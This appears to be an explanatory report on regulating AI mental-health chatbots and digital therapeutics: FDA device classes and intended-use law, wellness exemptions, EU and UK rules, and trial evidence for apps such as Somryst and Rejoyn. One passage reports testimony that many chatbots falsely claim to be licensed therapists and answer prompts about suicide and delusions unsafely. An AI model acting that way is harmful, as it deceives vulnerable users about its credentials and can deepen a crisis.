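# Validating and monitoring adaptive AI systems that intervene on human cognition

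## What these systems are and how medical software is authorised

In the United States, software that treats a psychiatric condition is a medical device, and its maker generally needs a decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. On November 6, 2025, the agency asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical product. In the scenario, described in FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), a doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depressive disorder. The patient is under increasing stress and has spells of tearfulness, but keeps turning down therapy and will only try software, so the doctor prescribes a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI model trained on huge amounts of text to generate language, and it talks much as a human therapist would. The patient uses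 it alone at home. Its label covers adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy, and it is a standalone treatment, meaning it has to work without a therapist's care.

The FDA asked its advisory committee what evidence it would want before the hypothetical prescription chatbot went on sale, what monitoring it would want afterwards, and what warnings the label should carry. The FDA then extended the scenario in steps. The chatbot would first be sold over the counter, then diagnose depression by itself, then cover several conditions "related to sadness", and finally treat patients aged 21 and younger. The committee thought all of these versions were riskier than the prescribed one.

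### What kind of system it is

The chatbot is a digital therapeutic, meaning software that itself delivers a treatment for a medical condition, usually supported by clinical trials. At the same meeting, FDA official Pamela Scott's *FDA Perspective* (2025) listed nine such products, including Somryst for chronic insomnia, Daylight for generalised anxiety disorder and reSET for substance use disorders. Rejoyn is closest to the example because it treats symptoms of major depression, though only in people who already take an antidepressant. According to the minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Scott described the existing rules as covering therapeutics that contain no AI and that supplement a patient's usual care. The chatbot contains AI and does not supplement usual care.

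A cognitive intervention is a system's output or action that is meant to change how the user thinks, feels or behaves. An example is the chatbot's reply inviting a depressed patient to examine the thought "I am a burden to everyone". The term also covers the same reply from a general-purpose assistant if it is meant for the same purpose, even though no doctor prescribed it and no regulator reviewed it.

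Regulators also care whether the software stays the same. The usual distinction is between locked and adaptive systems. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the briefing paper for the meeting, defines a locked model in its glossary as one that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and that does not change with use. Read literally, this would exclude most chatbots, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and can answer the same message differently even if nobody has altered it. It is more useful to call a system locked if it keeps the same input-output rule until its maker releases a new version, even if that rule fixes only how likely each reply is. An adaptive system changes its behaviour after release, through updates, learning from data or adjustment to each user. The distinction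 is a matter of degree, since a product with one new version a year is locked for nearly all of its life, while one with a new version every week is, for a patient, effectively adaptive.

The example chatbot can change in three ways:

- Its maker can release a new version.
- It can adjust to the person using it, say by remembering earlier conversations and choosing different exercises.
- Its performance can drift although nobody has touched it, because the people who use it, or the things they tell it, no longer resemble what its developers tested it on.

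A check that suits one of these changes can miss the others. The maker can test a new version before anyone uses it, but can't test adjustment to the user beforehand because it happens during use, separately in each home. Two patients who began with the same software may be receiving noticeably different therapy a month later. Drift doesn't change the code, so the maker can detect it only in data from actual use.

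### Device classes and routes to market

American device law, which was not written with these systems in mind, sorts products by how much regulation they need to give what the statute calls "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* counts about 1,700 generic types of device, each in one of three classes.

Class I devices need only general controls, which apply to nearly every device maker. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists duties such as registering the business, following good manufacturing practice, reporting adverse events and carrying out any recall the agency orders. Even a manual toothbrush counts as a device, though it is exempt from some of these controls. Most Class I devices reach the market without prior review.

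Class II adds special controls, which are requirements the FDA sets for a particular type of device. They can be performance standards, patient registries, set warnings on the label, data the maker must produce before sale, or surveillance afterwards. Class III devices need premarket approval. A device belongs in this class if it sustains life, is very important in preventing damage to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury, and the FDA knows too little to be confident that lighter controls would be enough.

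The agency describes the risk of Class II devices as "moderate to high" on one page and "low to moderate" in the briefing paper's account of the routes into that class. The legal test is more informative. Under FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), a device belongs in Class II if general controls alone cannot make it safe and effective enough, but there is "sufficient information to establish special controls" that can. The class therefore depends on whether enough is known to specify those controls, as well as on how dangerous the device is.

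There are three main routes to market, and they ask for different things.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket notification, or 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a comparable device (the "predicate") already legally on sale | That the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, meaning as safe and effective, in its intended use, its technology and, where needed, its test results |
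| De Novo classification | Low to moderate risk, new in kind, with no predicate | That general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with performance data and an account of benefits and risks |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use, demonstrated independently of any other product |

A new kind of device starts in Class III, the top of this scale, however harmless it is. FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that any device not on the market before May 28, 1976, when Congress amended the law, falls into that class automatically. A device can move to a lower class through a 510(k) if its maker can identify a suitable predicate, or through De Novo if there is none.

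EndeavorRx, a video game that treats attention problems in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), is an example of this process. FDA's *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024) records that the agency received a De Novo request from the maker, Akili Interactive Labs, on April 16, 2020 and put the game in Class II on June 15, well within the 120 days the law allows. This created a new type of device that other companies can use as a predicate, so they need only file a 510(k) and comply with the special controls. Scott's slides list two more products of this type, EndeavorOTC and Prismira, both for adults.

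The order also shows how the FDA arrives at special controls. It lists the risks of this type of device and a safeguard against each. The treatment might fail and leave symptoms to worsen, or it might trigger a seizure, spoil a child's sleep or lead to "screen addiction". Clinical testing and labelling address these risks. Software might also break down and delay access, so the maker has to verify and validate its code. The FDA then turns these safeguards into specific requirements. A clinical test has to use a validated measure of whether the therapy works and capture all adverse events. The maker has to describe every feature and function of the software. The label has to warn that the game is not a standalone therapy and does not replace the child's medication.

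This short list suits a product whose functions a reviewer can go through one by one. Requiring a description of "all features and functions" is reasonable for a game, but it is much harder to say what a complete description would be for a chatbot that composes a new reply to every message.

The example chatbot could not simply be authorised under an existing device type either. The nearest is the "computerized behavioral therapy device", which includes Rejoyn, Somryst and Daylight. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*, describes a prescription product that provides a computerised version of therapy for a specific condition, as an adjunct to outpatient treatment under a clinician. Its label must also carry the warning against standalone use. But the FDA's hypothetical patient has refused therapy, and the chatbot would be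 prescribed for standalone use. As of July 2026, eCFR's *Neurological Therapeutic Devices*, part of a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, had entries for digital treatment of ADHD, disturbed sleep and fibromyalgia symptoms, but none for a conversational therapist.

That leaves De Novo or premarket approval, and the choice depends on whether anyone can specify the special controls that De Novo requires. Scott's slides suggest that the FDA had not yet worked out most of these controls for therapy by generative AI (AI that composes new text or images). The slides pair every risk of existing digital therapeutics with its special controls. For generative AI therapy, they list hazards and the harm that could follow, but the column for risk controls is mostly question marks. For a missed suicidal crisis, Scott gave two examples, an escalation plan and automatic detection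 of emergencies, followed by a question mark. For a physical illness that the chatbot mistakes for depression, or for bad therapeutic advice, there is only a question mark. The slides were prompts for discussion, not a ruling.

Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, told the committee that 510(k) review, the easiest route, is wrong for such tools and that the other two routes should require randomised trials. Her argument has some force, because 510(k) review assesses whether a product is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the FDA authorised a first therapy chatbot on the strength of a good trial, later ones could rely on their resemblance to it. It is not obvious how closely two language models resemble each other in the respects that matter to a depressed patient.

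### Evidence before and after release

All three routes end in a decision at one point in time. Premarket evidence is what the maker shows the agency before that decision: clinical trials, software tests, and studies of whether patients can use the product safely without help. For mental health devices, the FDA normally looks for randomised trials, because people in behavioural studies often improve on a placebo. Post-market surveillance is the collection and review of safety and performance data once the product is in use. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain adverse events and product problems. Patients and clinicians may also report them but do not have to. For a prescribed chatbot used alone at home, this voluntary reporting relies on the patient.

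The FDA treats evidence gathered before and after marketing as partly interchangeable. In its briefing paper, it describes balancing the two so that useful products are not held up. Delays matter because, according to the same paper, 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness and many of them do not get consistent treatment. Each additional year of trials prolongs the time they go without it.

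Relying on surveillance to supplement premarket evidence is fairly safe for a locked product, because the product on sale is the same one that was tested. Surveillance then mainly has to catch harms too rare or too slow to appear in the trial. For an adaptive chatbot, the trial describes only the system as it was during the trial. Once the chatbot has been updated a few times and has spent some months adjusting to its users, surveillance may provide the only evidence about the system patients are using. The law has one tool made for this problem, a change control plan that the agency reviews in advance, but it covers only changes the maker intends.

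At the November meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen concluded that analysis of drift belongs in premarket review, not after the product is on sale. He accused the FDA of habitually approving products first and investigating problems later. Zuckerman doubted that anyone could properly evaluate a constantly changing system, least of all an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built and tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot, instead proposed that developers test their own systems continuously and the FDA audit how they do it. Abrams is surely right that makers can be required to show beforehand how they would detect drift. But premarket review cannot determine whether drift will happen, because it comes from users and circumstances that do not yet exist at that stage.

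### Where things stand

The agency had already authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by the time of the meeting. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 on the FDA's list in September 2026, none of them using generative AI or a large language model. Most of these devices are unlike systems that intervene on cognition. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that growth in AI devices was concentrated in diagnostic specialties that work with images. Software that looks for a tumour on a scan is designed to inform a doctor, not to change how the patient thinks, and somebody can usually check later whether it was right.

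By late 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices. Tens of thousands of mental health apps were on the market, most of them sold as wellness products that the agency never reviews. On November 20, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* that the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise that the FDA has given their chatbots a designation for faster review, which does not guarantee authorisation. Others report completed or ongoing randomised trials. The experts GAO cites want more high-quality studies and think it is too early for any chatbot to substitute for professional care.

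Many people already use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, although their makers do not offer them as treatment. According to GAO, nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said that they had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. All of them are too young for the FDA's hypothetical product, which is labelled for people aged 22 and over. Any effects that general-purpose chatbots have on a user's mood or beliefs are not tested in a trial beforehand, and their makers do not have a device maker's duty to report harm. For a prescribed chatbot, a regulator can ask for proof, and the next question is what evidence would show that such a system works and continues to work.

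## When software that affects the mind counts as a medical device

A regulator can ask for that proof only if the product is a medical device. Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. Because the definition depends on the maker's intent, the same breathing exercise can be a device in one app and unregulated in another.

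### Intended use, actual use and actual effect

The legal term is "intended use", which the regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. "Objective" means that a regulator infers the intent from outward evidence and need not accept the maker's own account. The evidence includes what the maker and its representatives say or write, how they design the product, and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

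How people actually use a product and how it affects them can be evidence of what its maker intended, but neither settles whether the product is a medical device.

When the FDA last revised the rule, some public comments argued that only promotional claims should count. The agency refused, citing decades of court cases in its reply (Federal Register, 2021). In one, a manufacturer of latex surgeons' gloves denied that it meant them for medical procedures. The court held that the gloves were devices, noting that the manufacturer's only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use and that the cornstarch stored with them was a type used only with surgical gloves. In another, a Minnesota shop sold synthetic marijuana as incense marked "not for human consumption", and a jury convicted the sellers of distributing misbranded drugs.

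A court treated honey as a drug because its seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases, although honey has no such effect. So a product doesn't have to work to fall under the law. One that does work can also be covered, even if its maker claims nothing. The FDA worries that if only claims counted, makers would escape review by making none or by making false ones. The Supreme Court has never settled whether claims are required. In a tobacco case in 2000, the majority left the question open, while four dissenting justices pointed out that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed".

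Under the regulation, a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises may show that the company intends that use. Knowledge alone is not enough if the device is already legally on sale and health care providers use or prescribe it for something new. A consumer chatbot that has no authorisation and that people use at home doesn't meet these conditions, so its maker can't count on the exception. Such a chatbot still isn't necessarily a device, because the regulation states only that knowledge "may" show intent.

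### The wellness policy and enforcement discretion

In 2016 Congress amended the device definition to exclude software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. It also adds the agency's own policy for other products that have only a general wellness purpose and pose little risk to anyone's safety.

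Makers may claim that a product relieves stress or improves concentration, self-esteem or sleep, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. They may also mention a disease, but only to connect it with healthy living. For example, the agency allows a claim that software that tracks a user's sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". An anxious person choosing an app may see little difference between that and treatment, but the difference determines whether the maker has to go through device regulation.

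The two groups of permitted claims also differ in legal status, as a table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) shows. Software that makes only claims from the first group is not a device. Software that mentions a disease may be a device, but the FDA exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce requirements that legally apply. The FDA can change that policy by issuing new guidance, but only Congress can repeal the statutory exclusion that covers the first group.

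Enforcement discretion also covers some software for people with a psychiatric diagnosis. The FDA's briefing paper for the November hearing gives the example of an app that offers such patients a "skill of the day", a coping technique they can open when their anxiety rises. Another app sends educational information, reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. Developers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. NIH's *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024) advises them to document their reasoning in case a regulator asks later.

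The FDA's test for low risk suits hardware better than conversation. A product fails if it is invasive or implanted, or if it involves "an intervention or technology", such as lasers or radiation, that may endanger people without specific controls. A neurostimulator sold to improve memory fails because of its electrical current. The quoted phrase could also cover a conversation that deepens a suicidal crisis, but none of the products that the guidance lists as too risky harms people through what it tells them. The agency also advises makers to check whether it actively regulates products of the same type. It does regulate computerised behavioural therapy, so a chatbot that delivers something similar is less likely to qualify as low risk.

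The January 2026 revision did little to clear this up. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that every change concerns products with sensors, particularly wearables. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product under certain conditions, although the FDA told companies in 2025 that such features could not. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency made the change without public input and that its commissioner announced it at a consumer electronics show. The Congressional Research Service points out that the new text does not specifically address AI-enabled products and that questions remain about generative AI.

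One addition, in the FDA's passage on sensors, rules out products whose labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or includes guidance on treatment. If the agency applied the same list to chatbots, a company would have to control what its software tells users as well as its advertising claims. This would be difficult with most chatbots that discuss feelings, because they would soon mention depression.

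### The United Kingdom and the European Union

European law also starts from the maker's purpose but relies on narrower evidence of it. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose as the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention the circumstances of sale. The regulation's preamble adds that general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and well-being are not medical devices. In 2012, under the previous law, the EU's Court of Justice considered BioSemi's system for recording electrical activity in the brain, which the company did not intend for medical use. The court held that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

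EU law is stricter once software qualifies as a medical device. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software in class IIa, the second-lowest class, if it supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I. An independent certification body has to assess the product or its maker's quality system for class IIa and above. A separate rule covers therapeutic devices that use their own diagnosis to guide treatment. EU guidance applies it to software that treats depression and adapts the therapy to its own diagnostic feedback, which puts that software in class III. A standalone chatbot that assessed its patient and changed the therapy accordingly could well be in class III too.

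The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance in February 2025 on when digital mental health technology counts as a medical device, based on the product's medical purpose and its functionality. An app that only presents written advice about depression may do too little to count, whereas one that processes what a user enters and tailors therapy to it is much more likely to qualify. Considering functionality is useful because a company cannot change what its product does by rewording an advertisement. But the MHRA still requires a medical purpose, so a sophisticated chatbot that claims only to help with everyday stress can fall outside the definition. The FDA makes a comparable distinction in its enforcement discretion, but frames it in terms of risk.

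### Four products

The hypothetical chatbot for major depression is a device in all three jurisdictions because it is labeled as a treatment for a disease and a doctor prescribes it. A disclaimer elsewhere in the app would not change that.

Ash, a consumer chatbot from Slingshot AI, is much harder to classify. At the November hearing, the company presented it as a wellbeing app for daily struggles such as stress and relationship problems. On its website, the company tells users that Ash "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders", does not replace professional help and is not for emergencies. Judged by those claims alone, Ash is wellness software of the kind Congress has excluded from the device definition.

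Ash's design partly suggests otherwise. Slingshot calls the AI underneath Ash "the first foundation model for psychology" (a foundation model is a large AI model on which developers build products). A slide deck on AI in mental health, which uses Ash as a case study, describes training in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and four other approaches that therapists use with patients. In one of Slingshot's demonstrations, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder is about to travel and worries about being able to wash their hands. A general chatbot lists ways to keep washing, which may feed the compulsion. Ash asks about the trip and how the user has handled travel before. Ash's reply seems better, but it is also evidence that the company expects people to use Ash for help with a diagnosed disorder and has prepared the software for this.

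John Torous, a member of the committee, asked Slingshot's psychologist Thomas Hull how the company separates wellness from medical use. According to the FDA minutes, Hull pointed to repeated disclosures that Ash cannot diagnose and must be paired with professional care, which is a strange condition for a product meant for ordinary stress. Even so, Ash probably falls outside US device law as long as its claims stay the same, because the techniques therapists use for anxiety disorders also help with everyday worry, so the design fits either purpose. Ash would immediately fall under device law if an advertisement promised relief from depression.

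The third case is a general-purpose chatbot that people use as a therapist. Its maker offers it for writing, coding and questions of every kind. Ami Bhatt, who chaired the hearing, placed such tools outside the meeting's scope, and in practice the FDA does not treat them as devices. But their makers almost certainly know how people use them. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, report from their research at the institute Data & Society that large language models "regularly function as mental health tools". The makers' knowledge of this use is at least relevant evidence under the American regulation, but it would count for much less under the EU definition.

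A general chatbot can also generate claims that nobody at the company wrote. In another of Slingshot AI's demonstrations, a user asks a general chatbot whether it can act like a therapist. It says yes, adds that it has no licence, and offers to teach CBT techniques. Two researchers, Agnew and Ong, told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. The regulation counts statements by a maker or its representatives as evidence of intent, but it does not settle whether a generated sentence is such a statement. If it is, a company's product could acquire a medical intended use that no employee chose. Otherwise, a chatbot could keep offering treatment while its maker truthfully said that it had never advertised any.

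Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, are the furthest from device law because their makers sell conversation and company and make no claim about a disease. Loneliness is not a disease, although the chatbots may appeal most to lonely people who are also depressed. A chatbot would become a device if its maker promoted it as a remedy for depression. State laws on therapy and companion chatbots apply either way. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, urged the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as devices anyway. She said that teenagers and young adults with chronic conditions use them widely, often as mental health support, with no evidence that they are safe or effective. Her argument rests on how people use the chatbots, but to act on it under present law, the FDA would have to show, from such use or from the product's design, that the makers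 intended that use.

### Whether intention is the right trigger

One argument for classifying software by its intended use is that makers control their own claims. A company can find out which rules apply before it launches a product, and a regulator can read an advertisement before anyone is hurt. A test based on effect would also cover too much, since novels, sermons and video games all change how people think and feel. These are good reasons to keep intention somewhere in the law, but they are weaker for a product that writes its own sentences, because its maker has less control over what it claims. Control over claims also lets a company avoid review by choosing its words carefully.

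The next premise, that a company's claims about a product predict how people will use it, holds for a sleep tracker, which people mostly buy to track their sleep, but mostly fails for a chatbot that will discuss anything. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the committee about a grey area of products that companies market for one purpose and people use for their mental health.

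Finally, the uses a maker does not claim must carry little risk, or it would be reckless to leave them unreviewed. Diana Zuckerman's objection at the hearing bears on this premise and the previous one. She argued that wellness tools and mental health devices overlap, and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. A user may start an evening complaining about work and end it talking about suicide, while the maker's claims and the product's legal status stay the same. Agnew and Ong presented evidence that general-purpose models respond unsafely to prompts about suicide and delusions.

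Hull, who spoke for Slingshot earlier in the hearing, argued that the FDA's existing rules already address the main risks of low-risk wellness tools. He asked the committee to affirm that generative AI products can remain low risk under those rules, and warned against overly prescriptive new ones. The Slingshot AI slides list the company's safeguards: Ash discloses that it is an AI, discourages endless conversations, and switches to a safer mode and points users to human crisis services when a message suggests danger. The slides also cite an FDA policy from the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that light enforcement can promote innovation while protecting health. That policy suspended premarket notification and some other requirements for digital treatments of psychiatric disorders, according to National Law Review.

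The safeguards are sensible, but Hull's argument assumes that Ash is low risk, which is the point in dispute. If Ash is low risk, the wellness policy is adequate. Under that policy, the FDA does not intend to examine such products, so nobody outside the company has to check that the crisis detection works. The pandemic policy is also weak support because it dates from April 2020, before consumer chatbots of this kind existed.

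A better argument against the FDA treating products like Ash as devices while leaving general chatbots alone is that some users would probably move to a product with fewer protections. According to the slide deck with the case study of Ash, companies that build mental health tools already pay for safety testing and face uncertainty about their legal status, while general-purpose chatbots remain freely available and face no meaningful enforcement. Reason (2025) goes further and argues that mental health chatbots are best seen as wellness apps, which can be therapeutic without delivering what the FDA considers treatment. That describes the current legal distinction well enough, but it doesn't help much with a user whose problem turns out to be severe depression.

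Doctors have since made a similar complaint about consumer technology more widely. In August 2026 RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* drew attention to two papers in the medical journal *JAMA*. One is an essay by John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, which Henry quotes at length in *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*. Whyte compares wellness technology with dietary supplements, whose makers have been able to claim since 1994 that a pill improves memory without meeting the standard of proof for drugs. Supplements carry disclaimers, yet studies suggest that buyers still assume somebody has validated the products. Slingshot's defence of Ash relies heavily on similar disclaimers.

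Whyte wants the FDA to classify wellness products by what they do in practice as well as what they claim. Products that only support healthy habits could stay under enforcement discretion. Those that produce individual physiological insights or algorithmic assessments, or that influence whether people seek care, would need more validation and more openness about the evidence. He wrote mainly about wearables, and the proposal fits chatbots unevenly. It would cover a chatbot that tells a user whether to see a doctor, but might not cover a companion chatbot that gives no health advice, even if its user confides in no one else.

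The FDA has not yet chosen between these positions. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which proposes testing methods and a way to grade risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not help developers determine whether a given function is a device at all. The agency says only that "some or all" of the current uses of generative AI in health care may lie outside the focus of its oversight. Comments closed on October 19, and Covington's lawyers expect that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's earlier policy on AI devices, they note, emerged partly through individual authorisations, well before it issued any guidance. If that happens again, the first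 decisions on therapy chatbots will show what the agency requires of companies that seek authorisation, but much less about how it will treat products like Ash, whose makers maintain that they don't need it.

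## The clinical evidence accepted for digital therapeutics

Companies that seek authorisation for a digital therapeutic have to show that it works. Under the FDA's device classification rules (21 CFR 860.7), a device is considered effective if valid scientific evidence shows that it will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. Randomised trials qualify as valid evidence, but so can partially controlled studies and well-documented case histories. The rules set no minimum size for the improvement.

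A clinically significant result is one that a patient or doctor would care about. Statistical significance is based on the p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. A very large trial can produce a tiny p-value for an improvement that no patient would notice, and a small trial can fail to reach statistical significance for a useful improvement.

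Engagement and user satisfaction are even weaker evidence of benefit. Motivista, an app that the FDA cleared on July 30, 2026, treats the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and pleasure. In its trial, the Motivista group improved more than the group given a comparison app, even though they opened their app on fewer days (an average of about 69 of 112, compared with 80), according to the summary published by FDA (2026). Rejoyn, an app for depression, missed statistical significance in its trial's main analysis, although 85% of its users were at least "somewhat satisfied" with the sessions, according to the summary published by FDA (2024).

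### What the trials found

The FDA writes the decision summary for the first product of a new type. In a 510(k), the applicant writes the summary and the agency publishes it, so the summaries for Somryst, Rejoyn and Motivista are their makers' accounts. Innolitics, which runs an online database of FDA device records, reproduces the summaries for reSET, EndeavorRx and Somryst. The table gives the treatment group's figure first.

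| Product and condition | Participants and length | Comparison group | Main outcome | Dropout or missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reSET, substance use | 507 adults, 12 weeks | Standard outpatient therapy, no software | Abstinent in weeks 9–12: 29.7% against 16.0% | 27.8% against 36.5% left treatment |
| EndeavorRx, ADHD | 348 children, 4 weeks | A different video game | Gain on a computer test of attention: 0.93 against 0.03 | 3% of all participants did not finish |
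| Somryst, insomnia (larger trial) | 1,149 adults, 9 weeks | Website on general health | Fall in insomnia score: 8.6 against 2.9 points | 56% against 41% had no score at week 9 |
| Somryst, insomnia (smaller trial) | 303 adults, 9 weeks | Web pages about insomnia | Fall in insomnia score: 7.8 against 2.9 points | 12% against 7% had no score at week 9 |
| Rejoyn, depression | 386 adults, 6 weeks | Sham app with a memory task | Fall in depression score: 9.0 against 7.3 points (not significant) | 15% of each group stopped early |
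| Motivista, schizophrenia | 457 adults, 16 weeks | Control app with lessons and check-ins | Fall in negative-symptom score: 6.8 against 4.2 points | 14% against 11% had no score after the start |

Somryst, which teaches cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, has the most convincing results. Both trials tested SHUTi, an equivalent program that ran in a web browser. The main measure, the Insomnia Severity Index, runs from 0 to 28, so an extra improvement of five or six points is large.

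The larger trial's weakness is that it lost many participants. According to the summary in Innolitics, 157 of the 250 SHUTi users who had a score at week 9 responded to treatment (62.8%), compared with 48 of 342 in the control group (14.0%). Counting everyone without a score as a failure lowers those shares to 27% and 8%. SHUTi users still did better under that harsh assumption, and the smaller trial found a similar difference with far fewer scores missing. After a year, SHUTi users in both trials were still about 3.5 points ahead.

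The reSET trial supports the combination of computer lessons and rewards, but it doesn't establish how much the lessons added. Everyone in the trial attended an outpatient programme, but the reSET group replaced two hours a week of face-to-face therapy with lessons on a computer. They could also earn vouchers for completing lessons and for drug-free urine tests. Most prizes were worth about $1, a few as much as $80 to $100, and the control group could not win any. Rewarding abstinence, known as contingency management, is a treatment in its own right. The FDA noted that nobody had evaluated reSET's benefit without the incentives.

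The overall result also hid worse outcomes among patients who mainly used opioids. At the end, 5.7% of these patients in the reSET group were abstinent, against 15.9% in the control group. The FDA excluded them from the authorised use. The maker, Pear Therapeutics, later obtained clearance for a separate product, reSET-O, for people taking buprenorphine for opioid addiction. The Innolitics record describes a trial of 170 patients in which both groups received contingency management, which made the comparison fairer. Fewer patients dropped out with the software (17.6% against 31.6%), but the trial did not establish that it increased abstinence.

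EndeavorRx's main outcome was the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA), a computerized laboratory test that measures how quickly and consistently a child responds. Children who played EndeavorRx improved on it, and the control group barely did (p=0.006). But the FDA's summary, in Innolitics, reports no statistically meaningful difference in an analysis of seven rating scales completed by parents or clinicians. Since both the game and the test require a child to react to targets on a screen, part of the gain may come from practice at a similar task. Colder Carras, a researcher unconnected with the maker, asked in PsychiatryOnline whether the game would change how children get on with family and friends.

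The FDA relied partly on a second study, in which 206 children used the game for two separate months. Parents and clinicians rated them as less impaired after the first month, and children who improved more on the TOVA also did better in reading and maths. This is some evidence that the test relates to schoolwork. However, every child received the game, so the study cannot separate the game's effect from the effects of practice or raised expectations. Because of this gap, the FDA authorised EndeavorRx only to improve attention "as measured by computer-based testing", and the label warns that children may not improve in typical behaviours such as hyperactivity.

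Rejoyn's trial measured depression with the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, on which an interviewer scores symptoms from 0 to 60. The planned main analysis covered the 354 participants who had completed at least one session and had at least one later assessment. The Rejoyn group improved by 1.78 points more than the sham group, but the p-value of 0.0568 was above the significance threshold of 0.049. A supporting analysis of all 386 participants found a difference of 2.12 points, with a p-value of 0.0211.

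Including people who never used an app or never returned for assessment would normally dilute an effect, but here the effect grew, presumably because of how the analysts estimated missing scores. The benefit was around two points in both analyses, and its small size matters more than the narrow miss of statistical significance. By week 10 the difference in the main analysis group had shrunk to about one point, which the maker's own summary describes as not clinically significant. Otsuka (2024) announced that Rejoyn "reduced depression symptoms" in the trial. Symptoms did fall in the people who used it, but they also fell by more than seven points in the sham group.

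Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial*, examined after the fact whether a patient would notice the difference. Several of them work for Otsuka or Click Therapeutics, which developed the app together. They compared changes on the scale with changes on two other depression measures and concluded that an improvement of 8 or 10 points is meaningful to an individual. Of the participants with week-6 scores, 50.3% on Rejoyn improved by at least 8 points, against 44.9% on the sham. For 10 points, the shares were 44.7% and 35.4%. The odds of meaningful improvement were therefore 24% and 47% higher on Rejoyn, but both confidence intervals include no difference.

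Motivista met its target (p=0.0003). Click Therapeutics (2025) gives its standardised effect as 0.36, between the conventional marks for a small effect (0.2) and a moderate one (0.5). The company also calls the result a "62% relative improvement", which sounds more impressive but describes the same 2.6-point advantage over the control app. Fifty-seven participants had no assessment after the start, but the result held under different assumptions about their missing data. The benefit to everyday life is less clear, because the published summary lists social functioning and patients' own ratings of improvement among the secondary outcomes but gives results for neither.

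### How to build a sham app

People in trials often improve for reasons unrelated to the treatment. They may expect to get better, appreciate the attention, or enter the trial during a bad spell that would have passed anyway. In the trial of the Rejoyn app, the sham group's improvement was about four times the extra benefit from Rejoyn. A trial that only compared users before and after treatment would have included both in the app's measured benefit.

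A drug company can make a placebo pill that looks like the real one, but an app developer has to build a second product that takes similar time and attention and lacks the active ingredient, which means deciding in advance what that ingredient is. Rejoyn's two main parts are the Emotional Faces Memory Task, in which users see a series of faces and recall the expressions, and a set of short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy, each with an activity. The sham replaced the faces with emotionally neutral shapes, kept the text messages and left out the lessons. It matched the memory task for time and attention, but Rejoyn users also had a lesson in each session, so their treatment differed in amount as well as content.

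The trial protocol, *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)*, explains that the sham app was meant to guard against "demand characteristics", cues that lead participants to behave as they think the researchers expect. A sham app helps only if participants find it believable. The makers of Rejoyn and Motivista describe their trials as double-blind and say patients were "blinded to hypothesis". Participants could see what their app did, but the researchers did not tell them which app was expected to work.

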